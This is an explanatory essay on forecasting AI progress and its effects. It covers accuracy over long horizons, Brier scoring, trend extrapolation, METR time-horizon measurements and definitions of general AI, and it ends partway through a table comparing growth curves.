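# Forecasting the effects of general AI: the near term and the long run

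## The claim and the terms it uses

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and how it will affect the economy and society. Forecasters use trends in computing power and test scores, surveys of researchers, prediction markets, and the history of earlier technologies such as electricity. Some of their questions can be answered within months, while others concern 2050 or later. Many of the later questions depend on general AI (often called "AGI", for artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as humans.

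A common view is that the next few years and the next few decades are different sorts of problem. A careful forecaster can predict near-term AI with some skill, on this view, while the effects of a general AI over decades are deeply uncertain. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. As an argument, the view runs like this:

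1. Forecasts lose accuracy as the forecast horizon grows, that is, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about.
2. Near-term AI progress follows measurable trends.
3. General AI would disturb the processes those trends depend on.
4. The social effects of general AI depend on choices and institutions that no trend captures.

Therefore near-term forecasts of AI can be skilful, while the long-run effects of general AI are deeply uncertain.

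Premise 1 is not specific to AI. Its best-known support comes from politics and economics, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert accuracy fell toward chance about five years out (reported in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 2019). The optimism comes from Premise 2. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, finds real predictive signal in the growth of computing power and in scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

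Premise 3 is specific to general AI. If AI systems do much of AI research, better AI helps produce still better AI faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of what might come after general AI, treats such loops as a particular obstacle to reliable forecasts. Premise 4 would hold even if capability rose smoothly, because legislatures, employers and customers would still have to decide what to do with it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the history of long-term technological prediction, recounts that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic impact to ten years.

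The argument has a weakness, because its conclusion divides the future by date while premise 3 divides it by an event. If general AI arrives two years from now, the disturbance will fall within the near term, and the trends behind premise 2 may stop holding before the forecasts based on them reach their target dates.

### A published version

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, makes the claim in nearly these terms and makes the same division between the near term and the long run. Shiller, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimates how many "digital minds" there will be between now and 2050. These are AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, which make them natural candidates for moral concern. Writing in late 2025, Shiller thinks present trends will probably continue to 2030 "without too much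 doubt", after which things get "increasingly murky".

Part of the reasoning is that five years leaves firms little time to redirect their industrial plans and carry out new ones, and that norms change slowly. Beyond five years, the uncertainty compounds, because 2035 depends a good deal on what happens in 2030, and 2040 on what happens in 2035. Shiller also cites as sources of uncertainty the choices people make about how to deploy the technology, and world events that arise from the dealings of many countries, each with its own internal politics.

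Shiller concedes that general AI might arrive at any moment, so even 2030 might be hard to predict. But Shiller argues that companies would not deploy it everywhere at once, and that it would not immediately remove physical limits such as infrastructure and supply chains. For comparison, smartphones took about ten years after the iPhone to saturate their market. Even if general AI arrived in 2027, Shiller would regard the estimates for 2030 as reasonably reliable.

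That reply is decent but limited. Slow supply chains and slow customers hold back the use of AI much more than they hold back what a system in a laboratory can do. So the reply helps defend a forecast of how many AI systems people will be using in 2030, which is what Shiller wants to estimate, but does little to defend forecasts of capability.

Shiller also gives figures for the murky period, estimating possibly hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% interval that spans several orders of magnitude. Someone can think the long run is deeply uncertain and still put numbers on it, though it is disputed how much those numbers mean.

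### Near and far, capability and social effects

People who argue about AI forecasting often set a question like "how will next year's model do on a coding test?" beside one like "what will AI have done to work by 2050?" and put the whole difference in difficulty down to time. But the subject has changed along with the date. It helps to pull the two apart:

| | Capability | Social effects |
|---|---|---|
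| **Near** | How long a software task will AI complete with 80% success by the end of 2026? | What share of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2030? |
| **Far** | In what year will general AI exist? | What share of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050? |

Premise 1 is about moving down a column, while Premise 4 is mostly about moving across a row. Someone who compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one cannot tell which premise explains the difference.

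Forecasters have answered versions of all four questions. The two on capability come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The near-term question uses a measure called the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, or four times in five in the stricter version used here, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is unrelated to the forecast horizon. When the survey opened, the best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median superforecaster, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, expected nearly the same. On 8 May, METR added a preview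 of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that the median expert had expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks, so a question can be hard to forecast even when it is near-term and the trend is well measured.

The near-term social question may be the easiest of the four. Labour force participation changes slowly, largely with the age of the population. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and AI specialists, who expected only small declines from this demographic change. Their forecasts varied more when they were asked to assume very rapid AI progress by 2030. Under that assumption, the median economist expected participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, with an 80% interval of 45.5% to 61% for 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's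 summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

Karger and colleagues then found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run reflected different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and comparatively little reflected different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. This gives premise 4 some indirect support. It is indirect because disagreement is only a proxy for error: experts can agree and all be wrong, and nobody can check the 2050 forecasts yet.

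The table omits a step between its two columns. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The first is capability, when a system that can do a task exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability is part of products and workflows that many people use. The third is social effects, when the capability measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

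How long the gaps last is an open question. When American factories took up electricity, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which would make the history of electricity a poor guide. Shiller's defence of the 2030 estimates depends on the gap between capability and deployment staying wide for at least a few years.

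### What counts as general AI

No one can say in what year general AI will exist without first defining it, because the answer changes by decades depending on the definition. OpenAI's charter describes systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some forecasters require AI to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Others prefer the term "transformative AI", which they define as AI that brings a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Because that definition includes social effects, forecasting when transformative AI will arrive also means forecasting its deployment and everything that might slow it down.

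Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, a general AI system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question also asks when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where the criteria are easier to meet, the community's median in early 2026 was about 2033. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning without a known date, notes that a February 2026 article in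 *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already qualify as general AI.

The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts a lot. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. For the "full automation of labour" it was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together, since an occupation seems to be just a bundle of tasks. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Sarma and colleagues, who report these figures, treat the gap between the two milestones partly as an effect of framing. The gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled forecast.

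Forethought still defends the vague term, comparing it to the phrase "inside the cloud" as used by hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. From the valley, the phrase is useful enough that they pack ropes because of it. On the slope, the mist thickens gradually, and there is no exact moment when they enter the cloud. The term "general AI" may likewise be good enough for planning at a distance but become less useful as general AI gets close. For near-term forecasts, a narrow question with a number in it, like the one about METR's time horizon, works better.

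### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

The conclusion of the argument uses the word "skilful", which needs a measure. The usual one comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts:

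Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (The formula in the 1950 paper adds up the errors on "yes" and "no" separately, so its numbers are twice as large.) Suppose two people forecast the same four events:

| Did it happen? | Forecaster A | Squared error | Forecaster B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.64 |
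| No | 20% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.81 |
| No | 10% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.045** | | **0.37** |

Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is better than B's score. Nearly all of B's total comes from two confident mistakes. Overstating confidence also worsens the score on average. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, their expected score rises to 0.30.

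Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found poor calibration: when the stated chance was 80% or higher, it rained no more than half the time. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be useless, though. In a smaller example from the same paper, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecast of 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. On Brier's 1950 scale, where lower is better, that constant forecast scores 0.42, and the actual forecaster scored 0.19. Meteorologists call this improvement skill. Here the forecaster removed about 55% of the error that the constant forecast would have made.

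The 30% in that example is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The cases chosen as comparable are the reference class. Starting from a base rate and then adjusting it is a good habit. The Good Judgment Project was a team of volunteers that won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Its trained forecasters noted which techniques they used for each answer. According to AI Impacts, the answers that relied on comparison with past cases had an average Brier score about a third lower than those that used the next-best technique. The questions were mostly about geopolitics, and few concerned events more than about a year away.

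People disagree more about which reference class to use for general AI than for rain. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects classes that might supply a starting probability for the worst outcome, human extinction caused by a superhuman general AI. One class is the arrival of newly capable species, such as humans, which caused about 7% of other species to die out, on a weighted average. Another is other proposed threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, for which the corresponding average is about 0.005% over fifty years. Depending on how the classes were chosen and combined, the starting probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

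Critics call what tends to follow "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection has some merit but is not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right, but the top of that range is still more than 1,600 times the bottom, and a forecaster who wanted to show skill on the question would first have to decide which base rate to beat.

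## How forecast accuracy changes with the time ahead

The usual support for premise 1 is Tetlock's finding about expert accuracy at five years, which comes from his Expert Political Judgment project. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Tetlock asked several hundred experts to put probabilities on political and economic outcomes around the world. Each expert answered about seventeen questions on each of four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. The questions included whether the governing party would keep its majority and whether growth would speed up. Most had three possible answers, such as "rise", "fall" and "stay about the same", so a random guess would be right a third of the time. The horizons ranged from one to 25 years, but when Tetlock published the results in 2005, hardly any of the forecasts for more than five years ahead had come due.

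The experts forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators about as well as someone who gave the base rate every time would have. Specialists struggled to forecast better in their own field than experts from other fields did. Some reviewers concluded that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but the results did not support this.

Accuracy fell only slightly at three to five years, though it was not far from chance to begin with. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) compared the scores for forecasts one or two years ahead with the scores for longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts, and had expected a bigger drop. The experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in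 outcomes at the shorter range and about 13% at the longer one. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16. For people forecasting outside their field, that gap shrank slightly.

The Good Judgment Project's forecasts, most of them made one to six months ahead, show how accuracy changes as a question's closing date approaches. An unpublished report, which Open Philanthropy reproduced in part, measured how well the forecasters separated events that happened from those that did not. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. Just before closing, both groups were nearly always right. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125, so most of their improvement came in the last four months.

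Some of that late improvement has little to do with foresight. Shortly before a deadline, the outcome is often partly settled, and anyone who follows the news can see it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and AI judgments, therefore leaves out every forecast made in the last week before a question resolves. Muehlhauser thinks the flat stretch between 375 and 125 days is at least compatible with superforecasters losing accuracy slowly over longer periods. It is, but it covers only eight months, which is little evidence for a claim about ten years.

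### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock used to be pessimistic about long-range forecasts. In 2015, he and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. But his original project had collected a few 25-year forecasts, and by 2022 researchers could score the ones about nuclear weapons and national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, published by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues in 2024, reports the results.

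The researchers chose nuclear proliferation and border changes to give forecasters a reasonable chance, since both change slowly and have known warning signs. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In each year they considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and estimated how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes by secession, force or negotiation. Forecasters spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions and had to answer in steps of 10%. Of all the answers, 65% were zero.

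The specialists had spent a good part of their careers on the subject or, in 1997, had written about it. There were 15 for nuclear weapons, across the two years, and 9 for borders. The table shows the Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues calculated, where lower is better. The "base-rate rule" gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the rule is harder to beat than it looks.

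| Topic | Years ahead | Share that changed | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

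Error grew with the horizon on both topics, and Tetlock and colleagues estimate that it grew 2.5 times as fast for borders. This is partly because borders changed more often. When changes are very rare, a forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by predicting none, but this gets harder as changes become more common.

Skill here is the share of the base-rate rule's error that forecasters removed. The nuclear specialists removed about two-thirds of it at ten years and about half at 25. On borders, specialists and non-specialists alike removed about a third at five and ten years but only about an eighth at 25. By this measure, the nuclear specialists did better at 25 years than the border forecasters did at five. These fractions are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places. The five-year nuclear scores mean little because they depend on a single event, Pakistan's tests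 in 1998.

Specialists identified future nuclear powers better than non-specialists did, and with fewer false alarms. At 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Across all three horizons, when non-specialists put the chance of a nuclear declaration above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

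This is the best available evidence of forecasting skill at 25 years, but it depends on only three countries. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only candidates that changed status, and they make up five of the 42 cases only because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. People who doubt that long-range forecasting is possible also object that the questions were too easy, since any newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden. Tetlock and colleagues largely concede this, describing their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", but they add that the specialists' advantage remains when only the three countries that changed count as hard cases.

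Luck is harder to rule out. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave, on average, an 11% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and the non-specialists gave 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used before 2007, they would have scored worse. We can't tell from one outcome whether 11% was a better estimate than 18%.

Expertise helped with forecasts about bombs but not about borders. Poast's 2023 commentary on the study, *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that a weapons programme is technical enough for well-informed outsiders to misread, and that they overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. A border dispute takes less technical knowledge to follow, so experts have less of an advantage. Tetlock and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that scientists understand the engineering requirements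 for a bomb much better than political scientists understand what causes borders to change.

Poast also questions whether researchers should score plain yes-or-no forecasts. A good theory usually yields a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if something else does. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability and war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and the major powers of western and central Europe did not go back to fighting each other. Poast considers the forecast "quite accurate" once the condition is taken into account. That is generous, because the forecast was never tested. Conditional forecasts show more of a forecaster's reasoning, but many can never be scored.

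### Why old technology forecasts teach so little

Forecasting nuclear weapons and borders is very different from forecasting how a new technology will fare. Muehlhauser tried to check the accuracy of past technology forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He found it difficult to learn much of value, even though many long-range technology forecasts exist and some are more than half a century old.

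Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to check. A forecaster in 1964 expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess program would count. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 can be compared with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Researchers checking a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only from age 15.

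The forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was perfectly calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Most old forecasts also lack a baseline, such as a simple extension of the trend or a poll of educated people at the time, so there is no way to tell a hard forecast from an easy one. Few of the forecasters had much reason to try for accuracy, since hardly anyone planned to check the predictions later.

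People who have scored collections of forecasts disagree, which is unsurprising given material like this. In 2013 Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term technology forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses. That conclusion depends entirely on their model of a random guess, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which set out to check at least 400 forecasts. Mullins treated each one as a prediction of the year in which something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so Mullins recorded an error of 13 years. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most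 people would call close, but Mullins counted the forecast as a miss because employment had passed 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser, who had asked for the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

The most useful of these exercises may be a list from 1967, in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of them to have been good and timely. In computers and communication, though, about 80% were correct. Accuracy depended heavily on the subject, even though the same two people made all of the forecasts, in the same book and for the same 33 years. Albright's comparison has most of the defects on Muehlhauser's list (for example, "very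 likely" is not a numerical probability), but it is hard to see how those defects alone would make the computer forecasts look more accurate than the rest.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later tried a simpler approach. He asked a small research firm to score non-fiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about technologies somewhat like AI and who were not famous merely for having been right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". In 1964, for example, Asimov foresaw telephones with screens on which people would read documents and look at photographs. Readers have disputed some of the verdicts, and the writers gave no probabilities, so the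 result is only a rough impression of their accuracy. It is still some evidence that people could say sensible things about technology decades ahead.

### Predicting the long-run effects of a programme

Randomised trials offer a way to study forecasting the effects of an action, which is a different task from forecasting an event. Some researchers in development economics have followed the people in a trial for as long as 20 years. The economist David Rhys Bernard uses a statistical model to predict the later results of such trials from the early ones, then compares the predictions with the measured results. The method relies on early outcomes that tend to correlate with later ones, as staying in school might correlate with higher earnings.

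Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* reports Bernard's finding that prediction error rose gradually and in roughly a straight line over horizons of one to 20 years, although there were too few data to rule out a curve. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested a method for predicting long-term effects from early measurements on nine long-running trials and found that its estimates tended to be too low. In an earlier paper with the same title, Bernard applied the method to a programme in Colombia that paid families who met conditions tied to education. It predicted the programme's effects well over five years but poorly over ten, because fewer useful early measurements were available for the longer prediction.

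These predictions come from a computer, so they cannot show how quickly human judgment gets worse. They do show that accuracy can fall steadily rather than suddenly, at least for quantities that researchers measure carefully. Bernard and the economist Eva Vivalt discuss much longer periods in a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 collection on the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay written in response, Bernard and Vivalt stress incomplete data and nonlinear dynamics, in which a small change can have disproportionately large effects. If they are right about the dynamics, a straight line fitted to 20 years of results is a poor guide to the next 100 years.

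### Why distance makes forecasting harder

The most familiar reason forecasts get less accurate further ahead is that shocks accumulate. Anything that happens this year can upset a forecast for next year. A forecast for 25 years ahead is exposed to 25 years of such events, each of which can alter the effects of later ones. Weather is the extreme case, since tiny errors in the initial measurements can spoil a forecast within weeks. Some other systems have forces that push them back toward where they were, so a shock may leave little trace ten years later. Much of the next section covers how fast shocks build up.

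Base rates also become outdated. A forecaster in 1997 could have counted how often borders had moved in recent decades, but had no guarantee that the rate would hold. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster where base rates are volatile. Their best forecasters came closest to treating risk as constant from year to year. This helped them in a calm period, but Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that it could make them much less accurate in a turbulent one.

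Long-range forecasting is also hard to learn. A weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow and adjust, but someone who made a 25-year forecast in 1997 had to wait until 2022 and may well have retired by then. Tetlock's 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war over 100 years, and those forecasts come due in 2097. Nobody improves at a task with feedback this slow, so people approach long-range questions with the habits they learned on short-range ones.

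If an event has a 20% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. People usually raise their estimates for longer periods by less than this. When forecasters in the study gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years, their later estimates mostly fell short of what that figure implied. The specialists on nuclear weapons came closest to the implied figures. Forecasters can correct this error with simple arithmetic.

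The evidence supports premise 1 as a tendency, since error grows with the forecast horizon on most of the questions that anyone has scored properly. In the original project, accuracy had declined only slightly at five years, and on nuclear weapons some forecasters still had considerable skill at 25 years. These results contradict the popular claim that expert forecasts become worthless at about five years. The rate of decline depends on the topic, and there is almost no evidence beyond 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolate further and estimate that border forecasters would be no better than a coin toss just after 50 years, while nuclear specialists would still do better than one at 100, but they fitted those curves to only three horizons.

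Premise 1 therefore supports the argument about AI less than it seems to. It gives a reason to trust a forecast for 2050 less than a forecast for 2030 on the same question, but it doesn't show that either forecast is good or that the 2050 one is hopeless. Anyone who thinks the long-run effects of general AI are deeply uncertain needs premises 3 and 4 to explain why forecasting them should be more like forecasting border changes than nuclear proliferation.

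## What extending a trend can and cannot tell us

Most of the long-range forecasts that researchers have scored came from people's judgment, but AI forecasters rely heavily on extrapolation, or extending a past trend forward. Premise 2 of the argument depends on this method. If a trend behaves regularly enough, a forecaster can work out in advance how large the errors are likely to be.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this for the cost of technologies. It starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The costs of many other products also fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, though usually much more slowly. Such a fall is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes.

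### How error grows along a trend

Actual costs move away from the trend line. Farmer and Lafond modeled them as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the slope, plus a random shock. Each change starts from the previous year's cost, including the effect of its shock, so the cost has no tendency to return to the old line.

Let K be the yearly volatility (the typical size of one shock), m the number of yearly changes on record, and τ the number of years ahead. The forecaster averages the m past changes to estimate the slope, then extends that slope from today's cost. Future shocks will push the cost off this path. Because the shocks are independent, their expected squares add up, so after τ years they contribute τK² to the expected squared error.

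The estimated slope is also slightly wrong, because past shocks distorted it. An average of m changes has an expected squared error of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its square is τ² times as large, which contributes τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add:

Expected squared error = K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m

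The typical error is K times the square root of A. Once τ is greater than m, most of the squared error comes from the slope. With six yearly changes on record (m = 6), the figures are:

| Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks (τ) | From the slope (τ²/m) | A | Typical error, in multiples of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.17 | 9.17 | 3.03 |
| 20 | 20 | 66.67 | 86.67 | 9.31 |

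At 20 years, the slope accounts for more than three-quarters of the squared error. The size of the error these multiples imply depends on the technology. For solar modules, K is about 0.15, so a typical five-year forecast from so short a record would be off by a factor of about 1.6. For DNA sequencing, K is 0.83, and the factor would be about 12. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile, which is a bad sign for extrapolating AI trends.

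### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. These included transistors, solar modules, many industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. For each technology, they pretended it was a past year, estimated the slope from five yearly changes, and forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. That gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

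The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. The shocks were not independent, since a year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another, a pattern called autocorrelation. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. In the example above, this correction raises the typical error from 3.03 to 3.89 times K at five years, and from 9.31 to about 12.3 times K at 20. But they chose 63% because it matched the errors. Estimates taken directly from the cost records averaged about 25%, so the higher figure may be making up for other faults in the model.

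Farmer and Lafond call their 20-year limit "somewhat arbitrary", and few of the records were long enough to test forecasts that far ahead. Beyond about 11 years, there were signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast. The selection of technologies also makes the method look better. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved over the full record, including the years they then forecast. They therefore dropped nuclear power, whose costs rose, although a forecaster at the time could not have known to leave it out.

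Even so, this is good evidence that simple extrapolation works for ordinary technologies and that its errors are predictable. Using 33 years of solar prices, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The records include some structural breaks, where the process behind a trend changes and the old trend no longer holds. The measured errors therefore allow for breaks of the size and frequency that chemicals and computer hardware have had, but not for a break larger than any in the data, such as AI systems might cause by taking over AI research. The formula also assumes that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the true path curves, A will understate the error, and the forecaster cannot detect this from the formula.

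### Two measures of AI progress

Unlike the price of a watt of solar capacity, AI capability has no natural unit. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to supply one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

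METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, used more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If these rates continued for two years, they would multiply the time horizon by about 13, 48 and 300, respectively.

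This is a large case of slope error. The period from 2019 to 2025 contains six yearly changes, as in the example. If time horizons behaved like the costs Farmer and Lafond studied, uncertainty about the slope would be the main source of error in any forecast more than about six years ahead.

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is ahead of the long-run trend, which implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, as calculated by Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*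 (2026). In January, Cotra had guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit the results. This puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between index scores are meaningful.

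Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the trend. It beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR also found that scores on a version of the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the cause is uncertain.

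### Two curves through the same data

Extrapolating the time horizon requires choosing a curve, and *AI 2027* has drawn the most argument over this choice. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario, in which AI systems soon automate AI research. The timelines model behind it gave substantial weight to curves that rise faster than an exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less, the doublings take 6, 5.4, 4.9 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

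Later doublings of AI's time horizon could be easier than early ones, because someone who can run a one-year project may need few new skills to run a two-year one. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. But this is an argument about what should happen eventually, and we can't tell from the data so far when, or whether, growth will speed up.

For example, both curves in the table pass through METR's January estimates of the time horizons of GPT-4 (3.5 minutes), released in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), released in November 2025. On the exponential curve, the time horizon doubles every 5 months. On the faster curve, the first doubling takes 6.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

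| Model or date | METR's estimate (95% interval) | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | 91 minutes | 65 minutes |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes (74–201) | 116 minutes | 86 minutes |
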